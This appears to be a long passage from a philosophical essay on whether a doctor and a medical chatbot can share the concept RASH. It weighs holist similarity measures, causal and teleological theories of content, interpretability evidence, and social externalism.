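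In the last example, someone who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with an imitation, even one made as similar to a diamond as possible. Things are always similar in some respect, and a person's behaviour can depend on which respect it is.

The argument about truth is weaker than it looks. Fodor and Lepore concede in a note that they know of no proposal that replaces identical reference with similar reference, and a holist who keeps reference identical has no trouble with the Nixon example. The argument about respects is harder to answer. Two concepts of a rash might differ only in whether spots that don't fade when pressed with a glass are an emergency. A single similarity score would hide that difference, even though it matters to the patient.

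### Distances without shared dimensions

Churchland proposed measuring similarity by distance. In his simplified picture of how a brain represents faces, each face is a point in a space whose dimensions stand for features such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. He thought the real space probably had at least twenty dimensions.

Fodor and Lepore reply that whether closeness in the space reflects similarity depends on the choice of dimensions. If we replaced the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike. Two people's concepts may also have different dimensions. Suppose you know roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and your friend has never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept NEBRASKA has a position on a dimension that your friend's concept lacks, so the space doesn't determine how far apart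 the two concepts are, and the old problem of comparing concepts between people with different beliefs remains.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, found a way to compare two activation spaces without matching their dimensions, and Churchland adopted it in his reply to Fodor and Lepore the same year. They present the same *m* stimuli to both systems and record the activation pattern each stimulus produces. Within each system, they measure the distance between every pair of patterns, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. They then correlate the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the distances in the two lists rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

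An example shows why the dimensions don't matter. Suppose a program counts how often each of three words occurs near "temperature" and near "injury" in a body of text, and uses the two counts as that word's coordinates. Turning the axes clockwise by about 53 degrees changes each point's coordinates from (*x*, *y*) to (0.6*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*).

| Word | Original coordinates | Coordinates after the rotation |
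|---|---|---|
| rash | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| bruise | (5, 20) | (−13, 16) |
| fever | (25, 5) | (11, 23) |

Every coordinate has changed, and the new ones are no longer counts of how often words occur near each other, since a count can't be −13. But the distances are the same. The distance from "rash" to "bruise" was √(0² + 15²) = 15 and is now √(12² + 9²) = 15. The other two distances are still 20 ("rash" to "fever") and 25 ("bruise" to "fever"). A space with 300 dimensions could contain the same triangle, so the two systems don't need the same number of dimensions.

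Laakso and Cottrell tried their measure on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They fed in measurements of the light from each sample in several codes, such as decimals and binary digits, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. After training, networks with the same code but different random starting weights had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different codes had correlations above 0.8. In a further experiment, the middle layer varied from three to ten units, and the average correlation was about 0.93.

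One code, quite unlike the others, gave a network only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. The number carried information about colour because someone had sorted the list by colour. These networks are the closest to the chatbot, since they learned about colours from an order people had imposed and never from light. In the second experiment, their correlation with networks that received the light measurements was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, and the match was better in their first experiment. Even so, the result fits badly with their conclusion that the measure finds similar contents however a system encodes its inputs. The codes that gave high correlations were already similar before any training, two of them almost perfectly so.

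Fodor and Lepore object that Churchland's measure compares states and not contents. Each dimension of a network's space corresponds to a unit in the network, not to a property such as animacy, so the measure can show at most that two brains or networks are in similar states. Someone still has to argue that similar states have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore also offer a counterexample. Suppose you and a friend both think of things as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Your friend has only these dimensions, while you also have one for how animate a thing is. The two of you might agree about rocks on the shared dimensions, but if you think that rocks are livelier than turtles, your concept of a rock is hardly similar to your friend's.

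The counterexample works against a comparison of shared dimensions alone, which is what Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to propose, but not against a correlation between all the distances. If you think rocks are lively and your friend doesn't, your ROCK is closer to TURTLE and further from BRICK than your friend's is, which lowers the correlation. Fodor and Lepore's main complaint still stands, because distances between activation patterns are facts about the vehicles of representation, and are evidence about content only if they help to explain what the thinker infers and does.

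### Holism with stable neighbours

A measure of similarity helps holists only if contents are fairly stable by that measure. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) investigates this with distributional models, which give each word a vector that depends on the words around it in a body of text. Such models are holistic because a word's vector reflects its relations to other words. They also avoid Fodor and Lepore's question about which properties to choose as dimensions, since the dimensions of a simple model are counts of nearby words.

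Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two things that might happen when a model takes in more text. *Absolute instability* is change in the positions of words, and *differential instability* is change in their distances from each other. Rotating the axes in the example above changes all the positions and none of the distances. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication, because what a word means in such a model is a matter of which words are near it. (They also say that rotation preserves city-block distance, the sum of the differences along each axis. It doesn't. In the example, the city-block distance from "rash" to "bruise" goes from 15 to 21.)

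They built their first model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but has a vocabulary of only 5,317. For each word, they counted the words within ten places on either side. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and rebuilt the model. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

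Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it three times. Adding Hemingway's three uses slightly changed the word's similarity to every neighbour, as critics of holism would predict. Its similarity to "understand", for example, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But its nine nearest neighbours were still the same words in the same order. Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. Adding his text replaced all nine of the word's nearest neighbours. The closest had been "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade", and they became "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

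For the second model, Grindrod and colleagues used Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting a missing word from the words around it. They trained it on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the philosophical ones, kept seven of its ten neighbours and gained "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics". The researchers conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. They regard the remaining instability as an advantage, since a good model of meaning should reflect changes such as "glass" coming to mean something to drink from.

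Four words illustrate this conclusion but are too few to establish it for a whole vocabulary. Word2vec also starts from random weights, and the paper doesn't report how much the lists differ between two runs on the same text, so some of the change in "atomism" may be noise. A more serious limitation is that the larger body of text always contained the smaller one. The models are therefore a good analogy for a person who learns something new or a chatbot retrained on more text, and they show that a holistic system can take in new information without every concept changing noticeably. They are a weaker analogy for two people who have lived different lives, and weaker still for a doctor and a chatbot.

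### Comparing models with people

Du and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, which amounts to asking which two are most similar. The 4.7 million judgements they collected covered less than half a per cent of the possible trios of 1,854 objects. They used these judgements to place the objects in 66-dimensional spaces, choosing positions that would predict the models' answers. The spaces grouped objects into kinds much as people do, and people could make sense of the dimensions.

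This is good evidence that models can reproduce the similarities people see between ordinary objects, but weaker evidence that they represent the objects in the same way, because a model might have learned from text which things people group together. The human space is also an average across people. Marti and colleagues found that people often disagree about such similarities, so a model could match the average better than many individual people do.

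The match seems worse in the details. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared the internal vectors of language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The vectors fell into broadly human categories, but they did not reflect well how typical of its category each item seems to people. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. A model could group both with the birds and still miss this difference, which affects what people expect when they hear there is a bird in the garden.

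Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their representations converge on the same geometry, even if they learn from different kinds of data, because all the data come from one world. To test this, they gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, then measured how much each item's nearest neighbours overlapped between the two. The overlap was greater for better language models. If this trend continued, a chatbot that had only read about rashes might come to arrange them much as a system that had seen them would. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or one or two shared neighbours in every ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

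Results like these also depend on how similarity is measured. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the literature for its many competing measures and calls for researchers to agree on some core principles. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair can't capture the shape of a whole space. For example, colours might form a closed ring in one system and a ring with a narrow gap in another. Nearly all the distances would match, but only in the closed ring could one pass from purple to red without a break.

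Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead researchers about mechanisms. Suppose the doctor groups rashes by how they look, and the chatbot groups them by the diseases that cause them. Rashes with the same cause often look alike, so the two sets of distances might match closely. The difference would show only with a rash that looked like one disease but came from another.

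### What the distances are distances between

Even a perfect match between two geometries doesn't show what any of the points represent. Suppose a chatbot represents measles, rubella and scarlet fever by three points, each at a distance of 1 from the other two. If the points for measles and rubella swapped places, every distance would still be 1. Larger systems can have similar symmetries. If a system placed COLD, COOL, TEPID, WARM and HOT at equal intervals along a line, reversing the line would preserve all the distances but swap HOT with COLD.

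Defenders can reply that such symmetries are rare in a rich conceptual system. The triangle formed by "rash", "bruise" and "fever" has sides of 15, 20 and 25, so it fits a copy of itself in only one way. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) developed this reply into a program in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*. The program matches concepts across systems using only the distances within each system, whereas Laakso and Cottrell had matched activation patterns by the colour samples that caused them.

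The algorithm starts with a medium-strength link between every concept in one system and every concept in the other. It strengthens a link between two concepts if their distances to other concepts are similar, giving most weight to concepts it has already linked strongly. It weakens a link if either concept has a strong link elsewhere. In Goldstone and Rogosky's example, John thinks that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores, but their MUSHROOM concepts can still correspond. John's ALLIGATOR is similar to Joan's CROCODILE but doesn't correspond to it, because John's CROCODILE is a better match.

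The simulations placed points at random in one system, copied them into another, and moved each copy slightly. A program then matched the points across the two systems, and it did better when there were more of them. With shifts of 0.3 per cent, it matched every point correctly less than half the time with three points per system, 74 per cent of the time with five, and 92 per cent of the time with fifteen. Each extra point adds distances that a wrong match would have to fit. These results count against Fodor's claim that similarity presupposes identical contents, since the program never compares contents. However, two people's concepts surely differ by far more than 0.3 per cent.

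Even a unique match only pairs one system's concepts with another's. Goldstone and Rogosky say that it doesn't reveal which things in the world those concepts correspond to. Two chatbots trained on the same text might have perfectly matching concepts, and we could still wonder whether either one's RASH was about rashes. A determined holist could answer that a concept's content is just its position in such a structure. She would then have to say that swapping the points for measles and rubella left their content unchanged, even if the chatbot now used the measles point whenever a patient had rubella.

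Most defenders will prefer to let something outside the structure fix what at least some of its points are about. Goldstone and Rogosky found that outside information and internal distances worked better together than either did alone. But Fodor and Lepore had already asked why anyone who lets outside links fix some contents should not let them fix the rest. If a link to red things gives the redness dimension its content, a link to dogs could do the same for DOG, and DOG's position in the space would no longer be needed to fix its content. The position might still help explain how someone thinks about dogs and what she infers about them.

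### One bad concept among a thousand

A high overall score can also hide a large difference in one concept. A system with 1,000 concepts has 499,500 distances between them, and only 999 of these, or 0.2 per cent, involve RASH. Suppose the chatbot's other distances all matched the doctor's perfectly, but its distances from RASH were unrelated to hers, though about as large and as varied as the rest. The correlation would still be about 0.998, so by this measure the chatbot would be almost a copy of the doctor even though it had rashes completely wrong.

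The same problem can arise even when researchers compare one concept at a time, whether they correlate only the 999 distances from RASH or list its nearest neighbours, as Grindrod and colleagues did when they found that "glass" had changed and "know" had not. If the chatbot's RASH were in the right place relative to 998 concepts but far too distant from MENINGITIS, its score for RASH would barely drop. Fodor and Lepore's point about respects applies here too. Someone could give the distance to MENINGITIS more weight, but she would have to know that it mattered, which she couldn't learn from the geometry alone.

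### Who decides what is similar enough

Grindrod and colleagues give two answers to critics who ask how similar two meanings must be. One is that there may be no threshold, because success comes in degrees. In their example, a guest tells a cook that he likes peas, and the cook serves him marrowfat peas, which he doesn't much like. The two had understood "peas" differently all along, but this counted as a failure only when the guest got peas he didn't like. The other is that there is a threshold, which we can find by observing when people complain of a breakdown. They take this idea from the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought the way to show that a strange object plays chess was to let sceptics play against it.

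Both answers depend on what people notice, so they suit peas better than rashes. A parent who describes a child's spots to a chatbot may never find out that it interpreted the description differently, or may find out too late. In medicine, the standard should come from the task and from someone who understands it, such as a doctor who knows which confusions would change the treatment. A chatbot that often mistook eczema for psoriasis might be similar enough to the doctor for deciding whether to call an ambulance, but not for choosing a cream. On the similarity view, the two would then share the concept RASH for the first purpose but not the second, and asking whether they shared it apart from any purpose would make no sense.

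## Content fixed by links to the world

Atomists think a concept's content is fixed by a relation between the concept and the thing it is about, and not by any inference. If a law connects rashes with the doctor's concept RASH, and a similar law connects rashes with the chatbot's, the two concepts have the same referential content, even though the doctor then suspects penicillin and the chatbot ranks hundreds of drugs. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one can both measure a patient's temperature although their insides have almost nothing in common. Atomists can therefore easily explain how the doctor and the chatbot share content, but have more difficulty saying what the relation is.

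### A cow on a dark night

The simplest proposal is that a concept refers to whatever causes it. Horses cause people to think HORSE, so HORSE refers to horses. But on a dark night a cow may cause someone to think HORSE. HORSE would then refer to horses *or cows on dark nights*, and the person who took the cow for a horse would be right. Every other mistaken use of a concept would count as correct for the same reason. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes that a theory has to exclude from what a concept refers to, such as a dose of LSD, a spoken question, and the image on the retina.

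Fodor's solution starts from the observation that cows can set off HORSE only because horses can. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, HORSE means *horse* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
2. Anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, but horses don't cause HORSE because other things do.
3. This dependence holds at each moment and is not a matter of what happened first.

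If something broke the link between horses and HORSE, the cow would no longer set off HORSE either, since it did so only by looking like a horse. If better lighting broke the link with cows instead, horses would still set off HORSE. The dependence runs one way, so HORSE means *horse*, and the thought about the cow is a mistake. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but salivating doesn't mean *food*. Once the dogs had learned the association, the bell could have kept working for a while even if food no longer made them salivate.

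None of these conditions refers to an inference. A farmer may recognise horses by their gait, and a child may recognise them by their manes, but for Fodor such beliefs only help keep the concept connected with horses. He describes the concept as "locked" to its property. *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts* (Molder, 1999) traces this metaphor to Loewer and Rey.

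Adams and Aizawa (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) object that an electrode in the right part of the brain could trigger HORSE whether or not horses could. The second condition would then fail for almost every concept. Researchers routinely intervene on neural networks in this way, though nobody does it to people's concepts of horses. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the features for California in a model that was reading about Dallas, their intervention didn't depend on any link between those features and California. Fodor could exclude such interference as abnormal, but he would have to explain what counts as normal without mentioning what the state means.

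It is also unclear why the dependence should hold at all. The obvious explanation, that HORSE means *horse* and people mistake cows for horses, is circular because the dependence was supposed to explain meaning. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor can't just describe imaginary thinkers who meet his conditions, and that we have to ask whether the laws that govern real thinkers' symbols show the pattern he needs.

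On Fodor's theory, the chatbot's RASH seems to mean *report of a rash*, because rashes cause RASH only through the words patients type. If the words stopped causing RASH, rashes would stop causing it too. But if rashes became invisible and nobody noticed them, the words would still cause RASH whenever someone typed them. By the same reasoning, a person's DOG seems to mean the image of a dog on her retina. One reply is that dogs produce many different images, sounds and smells, and that DOG would survive the loss of any one of them. Patients can likewise report a rash in many different words. However, as the Encyclopedia points out, there may then be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case the concept has no content on Fodor's theory. This problem is no worse for the chatbot than for a person.

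### What a state is for

The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure. The same column could be used as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and what it measures depends on what it is for. On *functional*, or teleological, theories of content, a mental state likewise represents dogs if its function is to register dogs, even if other things also trigger it.

A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even though it can't. Similarly, someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat is using a state whose function is to register cats. According to most functional theories, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type were selected for doing,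 whether by evolution or by a process such as learning.

Fred Dretske emphasised learning. A state that at first responds loosely to dogs can acquire the function of indicating them while a teacher corrects the learner's mistakes. If a fox triggers the state after training, the learner has made an error.

Ruth Millikan separates the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, which is whatever responds to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies this to the alarm calls of monkeys. The caller is the producer, and the monkeys that respond to the call are the consumers. If they dive into the bushes, and this saves them when an eagle is overhead, the call means that there is an eagle. It would still mean this if callers were often wrong, as long as the response evolved because of the occasions when they were right.

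Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory gives more weight to explanation. He first identifies the tasks that a system's history has shaped it to perform, then asks which relations between its inner states and the world explain its success at them. For example, a rat may find food by a new route because states in its brain correspond to places in the maze. On Shea's theory, the states then represent those places. He developed the theory for states below the level of conscious thought. In *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), he says it is premature to attempt a theory of content for concepts before we know more about how conceptual thought works. Applying his theory to the concept RASH, in a doctor or a chatbot, therefore goes further than he does.

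Functional theories also have a disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies and at other small dark things that move. We could say that evolution selected the frog's detectors for spotting flies or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* suggests, for spotting black dots, which were flies often enough to keep frogs fed. Many philosophers have proposed ways to decide between these descriptions, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none is convincing. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, similarly objects that the relations functional and informational theories appeal to never single out one precise content.

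### Dogs or fur

Suppose developers train two networks to sort photographs into dogs and other things. In the training set, every dog has fur and nothing else does. Each network ends up with a state, D, that makes it output "dog". The table uses invented numbers to show how often D comes on for pictures taken after training.

| New pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Furry dogs | 98% | 98% |
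| Hairless dogs | 91% | 6% |
| Fur rugs | 12% | 97% |

No one could have distinguished the two using the training pictures. Real networks can go wrong in the same way B does. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions one that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

On Fodor's theory, A's state means *dog* because the occasional rug sets it off only by looking like a dog. B's state means *fur* because bald dogs would not set it off, but rugs still would. B is therefore right that a rug has fur, and goes wrong only when it infers the answer "dog" from fur.

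Dretske's theory is harder to apply because training rewarded both networks for a state that came on for dogs and for fur. Fodor objected to Dretske that a fox would also have set off the learner's state during the lessons, so the learner might as well have learned *dog or fox*. A rug would likewise have set off B's state. Dretske's defenders can reply that if the training set had included a rug, it would have been labelled "not a dog", and training would have corrected the network. But that label depends on the labellers knowing what they meant by "dog". This is a serious problem for explaining how meaning arises in the first place. It matters less if we only want to know what a network represents, since we can then take the labellers' meanings for granted. Fodor's other objection, that nobody can say when learning stops, is also weaker for networks, because developers usually stop changing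 the weights on a definite day.

Millikan would look at what uses the state. If the network's output opens a dog flap, and the developers kept the network because it let dogs in, D means *dog* in both networks, and B performs its function badly. Shea's theory probably implies the same for a state that directly controls the output, since the task is to sort dogs. An earlier state that helps by picking out fur could still represent fur.

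More photographs won't settle the disagreement between Fodor and Millikan, because they agree about how B will classify any rug. They disagree about whether to call B a good detector of fur or a poor detector of dogs, and therefore about whether B's D has the same referential content as its owner's DOG. Reading D as *fur* is more useful for predicting B's failures, but calling them failures assumes that something in the network was supposed to be about dogs.

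### Checking the label on a feature

Freiesleben proposes two tests that a part of a network must pass before we say it represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must change how the network handles those instances. He thinks early work on image networks established much less than people assumed, because it relied mostly on the first test.

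One method, *network dissection*, compared the region of a picture where a unit was active with the region that a person had marked as, say, an aeroplane. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions covered. Even the best examples scored only about 0.3. The threshold for saying that a unit represented a concept was 0.04, which two regions of equal size reach when they share just under 8 per cent of their area. In one network, 37 units qualified as aeroplane units. When researchers later removed units, the network lost on average about 8 per cent of its performance on the relevant class, and 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that single units probably don't represent human concepts.

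He is more willing to accept that networks learn human concepts in some form. Developers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would hardly work if it had learned only accidents of its training pictures. Researchers can also look for a direction in the activation space that separates pictures with some property from pictures without it, then move along that direction to see whether the network's answers change. They found with this method that one network relied on red to recognise fire engines. But if basketballs were the only orange things in the pictures, a direction labelled "basketball" might stand for orange instead. Networks also use patterns that people don't. Noise too faint for a person to see can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Some of the textures that networks rely on predict the right answer in ordinary pictures, although people ignore them.

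Labels can also mislead because a label can fit a feature well by one measure and badly by another. P(rash | active) is the proportion of a feature's activations that involve rashes, and P(active | rash) is the proportion of passages about rashes that activate it. Researchers who look for what a feature's most strongly activating passages have in common are estimating something like the first. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about rashes, and a feature activates on 100 passages, 95 of which are about rashes. P(rash | active) is 95%, but P(active | rash) is only 9.5%. "Rash" would look like an excellent label by the first measure, even though the feature may be specific to nappy rash.

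Robert Rupert bases a theory of content on the second measure. On his view, a mental symbol for a natural kind refers to whichever kind sets it off most reliably. Suppose four of the six horses someone meets set off a certain symbol, along with all three donkeys and one of four cows. Horses account for half of the eight activations, but the symbol refers to donkeys, because they set it off every time. Rupert's theory would settle little about networks like B, since fur is not a natural kind, but it illustrates how a state can be about something other than its most common cause.

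More recent work on language models does better on Freiesleben's second test. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by the passages that activated them and the words they promoted, then checked the labels with swaps such as California for Texas. Anthropic's 2026 experiments labelled a direction by its effects and not its causes, so swapping "spider" for "ant" tested whether the direction had the right effects on answers that didn't contain the word. Many of these swaps failed, and when a swap fails, it is hard to know whether the label was wrong or the swap was badly done.

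Even if a model that only reads text did well on both tests, the disjunction problem would remain. The model encounters rashes only through descriptions of them, so a state that responds to those descriptions and leads to sensible questions about itching might stand for rashes or for descriptions of rashes.

### Butlin on diagnosis and prediction

Patrick Butlin tries to settle this by asking what the whole system is for. He assumes a functional theory, on which a part of a system represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about that thing. The part gets this function from the function of the whole system, because a system needs information about whatever affects its success.

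A chatbot built for medical triage succeeds if it identifies the user's condition and recommends the right action. To do this, it would almost certainly have to build a record of the user's symptoms and history, perhaps including a red patch on her calf. The advice will probably be good if the record is accurate, but it may be bad if the patch is really on her arm or is a bruise. The record therefore represents skin and redness, even though the chatbot receives only words.

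GPT-3, by contrast, was trained only to predict the next word. Its task was to produce likely continuations, so on Butlin's view it needed information about words and how they go together, and it represented the word "skin" but not skin. He considers the objection that GPT-3 knew facts about the world, since it correctly answered 64.3 per cent of the questions in a trivia test. If it could name the King of England immediately before John, one explanation is that it represented the fact that John succeeded Richard I. Butlin prefers the explanation that it represented sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" as common, partly because we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

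Butlin argues that when people use a word predictor to diagnose rashes, they give it only an *expedient* function, like that of a heavy book used to prop a door open. A *proper* function is one that guided how a thing's makers produced or modified it. In his view, only proper functions fix content, because when we explain a system's success by what it represents, we refer to the process that shaped it.

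### Assistants trained on results

Current assistants don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. Their developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever answers or actions earned a high reward. They also give it tools to search the web, run programs or change files. If a model earns a reward when a program it has written passes a test, its success depends on what the program does, not on how likely the text was. By Butlin's standard, such a model can represent programs and files as well as the words for them.

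The effect of this training on RASH is less clear. If the reward depends on whether raters like an answer, the model succeeds when the raters *believe* that it has identified the rash. A state that tracked what raters would call a rash would earn as much reward as one that tracked rashes, just as tracking black dots serves the frog as well as tracking flies. The case for the content *rash* would be much stronger if the reward depended on a later diagnosis by someone who had examined the patient. So we need to know what earned the reward, not just that developers used reinforcement learning.

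A thing's function can change without much change in its form. Selection shaped the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but its flippers aren't for flying. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function by recent selection, including selection that keeps the trait as it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This offers a reply if a defender of Butlin's contrast says that the model's RASH took shape while the model was predicting words, and that later training merely put it to use. If reinforcement learning would have altered RASH had it led to bad advice, then the state is still there partly because it leads to good advice. This wouldn't apply if the developers had frozen that part of the network and trained only the rest.

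A company might also build a medical chatbot around the model without changing its weights, by adding written instructions, a database and a connection to an ambulance service. The company designed the chatbot for diagnosis, so that is the proper function of the whole product, even if it isn't the function of the model inside. Butlin's argument supports attributing content to the product, as he intended. But if the only record of the user's symptoms is an activation pattern inside the model, the same pattern would represent a rash when considered as part of the chatbot and a word when considered as part of the model.

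### Whether predicting text takes a world

Butlin's opponents can accept his theory of content and still reject his conclusion about GPT-3. A rabbit's parts evolved because they helped rabbits leave offspring, yet some of its states represent dogs, because dogs affect how many offspring it leaves. Similarly, a system whose function is to predict words might need to represent whatever affects which words come next. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so a good way to predict the rest of a patient's story may be to keep track of the patient.

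The small Othello model learned only from lists of moves but came to represent the board, which shows that a system can come to represent what its data describe, at least in a closed world. Lindsey and colleagues found related evidence in a language model, which used some of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The words differ, so these features don't just stand for a word, though they might still stand for something that texts in all three languages have in common. Butlin's point about misconceptions doesn't decide the matter either, because a system that has to predict the mistakes people make in writing could do so by representing both the facts and what people wrongly believe.

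A predictor and a diagnostician still differ, as the case of a lying patient shows. She types that she has a rash when she doesn't, and describes it in detail. A diagnostic chatbot that records a rash has made a mistake that may lead to the wrong treatment. A pure predictor that continues as though there were a rash has predicted correctly, because that is how the text continues. It would do equally well with a rash in a novel. This suggests that the predictor's state is accurate if, *according to the text*, there is a rash.

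That concedes Butlin's point about whole thoughts, but not about the concept. "According to the text, she has a rash" is true or false because of the text, but the word "rash" still refers to rashes. A reader of a novel uses her ordinary concept RASH to follow the story. So even a pure predictor might have a concept with the right reference but few or no beliefs about any actual patient.

### Theories of reference without the human details

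Cappelen and Dever agree that we should look outside a network to find out what it represents. They compare content to the value of money. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so examining its fibres under a microscope won't explain why it is valuable. They think much research on interpreting AI systems makes this sort of mistake by looking for content in the details of the computation.

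Philosophers developed their theories of content for people. One might say, for example, that a person's visual experience represents a snake because their ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes, but an AI system has no such ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, in which we take a theory that works for people and remove the details peculiar to them. In the snake example, we might replace evolution with any history in which a state survived because it helped the system respond correctly, which could include training. If we remove too much, however, the theory becomes uninformative. A theory on which content depends on "some relation to the environment", for instance, would apply to every machine.

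To decide how much to remove, Cappelen and Dever ask what we want content for. They adapt an idea from Timothy Williamson, who imagines that a man called Alex believes he can read people's characters in their faces. Alex looks at a woman and forms three beliefs about her character. All three are false of her but happen to be true of a stranger in New Zealand. He also believes that she is in front of him. If we interpreted "she" to make most of his beliefs true, it would refer to the stranger, which is absurd. Williamson suggests that we should maximise a thinker's *knowledge* instead. Alex can know by looking that the woman is in front of him, but he can't know anything from reading faces, so "she" refers to the woman he sees. For machines, Cappelen and Dever think we should choose the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to *us*, the interpreters.

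Cappelen and Dever's imaginary credit-scoring program shows the appeal of this view. A bank can learn something about an applicant from a score of 550 if it takes the score to mean that she is a high risk, but it learns nothing it can use if it takes the score to mean some enormous combination of the numbers in her file that no one could express. Cappelen and Dever trace the first interpretation back through the program's training to human assessors who were already judging credit risk. They use other theories for other kinds of content and see no reason why one mechanism should explain them all.

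The difficulty is that interpreters want to know different things. The owner of the dog flap learns more from network B if she takes D to mean *dog*, at least as long as no other furry thing, such as a rug, passes the door. An engineer looking for the fault learns more if he takes it to mean *fur*. Cappelen and Dever accept that interests matter in choosing a theory of content. If they do, whether a chatbot shares the doctor's concept RASH could depend partly on who is asking and why. Cappelen and Dever are also too critical of research into the insides of networks. A history of training can give content only to states that exist, and researchers need experiments like the swaps to find out which states exist and what they do.

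### What the links leave out

A rash can cause a thought about rashes, but it is hard to see what could cause AND or NOT in the same way, since no one encounters conjunction or negation in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of causal theories usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for a state to have content, but not necessary. Logical concepts may therefore get their content from inferences instead. The doctor and the chatbot would then share AND because they reason with it alike, and RASH because each has the right link to rashes. This division is sensible, but it gives up the claim that inferences *never* fix content, and an atomist then has to explain why they do so only for logic.

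Concepts of things that don't exist are also awkward for atomists. Doctors once blamed melancholy on black bile, a fluid that doesn't exist. An atomist can say that the concept is a compound of BLACK and BILE, or that there is a law about what black bile *would* cause. Laws connect properties, not individuals, so the second reply would not help with a supposed individual such as Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once looked for near the Sun.

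The larger problem concerns modes of presentation. Functional theories are generally theories of referential content only, and Molder objects that Fodor's account also leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts, which explains why it is informative to learn that the morning star is the evening star. Two-factor theorists would attribute this significance to narrow content. Fodor attributes it to the type of mental symbol, but, as Aydede argued, it is hard to say when symbols in different heads are of the same type. On an atomist theory, the clerk who knows rashes only as code 17 can share referential content with the doctor as fully as any dermatologist does.

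## Content acquired through a shared language

People can think about things they have never come across and couldn't recognise, as long as they have a word for them that other people use correctly. *Social externalism* says this is possible because a concept's content depends partly on what the associated word means in the thinker's community. The chatbot has never come across a rash, but it learned the word "rash" from the writing of people who had. On this view, its concept might be about rashes for the same reason that a layperson's concept of a quark is about quarks.

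### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In 1975, Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But if someone like him points at an elm and says "this is a beech", he says something false, as Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) observe in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* So his "beech" must refer only to beeches. His conception of the trees can't explain this if he thinks of both elms and beeches simply as large trees that lose their leaves in autumn. Putnam's explanation was that speakers divide the labour. Some experts can tell the trees apart, and everyone else uses "beech" for whatever the experts would call a beech.

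Putnam's conceptions were poor, but Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that people can share content even when one of them has a mistaken conception. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it is painful and that it affects his wrists and fingers. The patient tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his leg. The natural description is that he had a false belief about arthritis. If his concept had been a private one that also covered pains in the thigh, his belief would have been true, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

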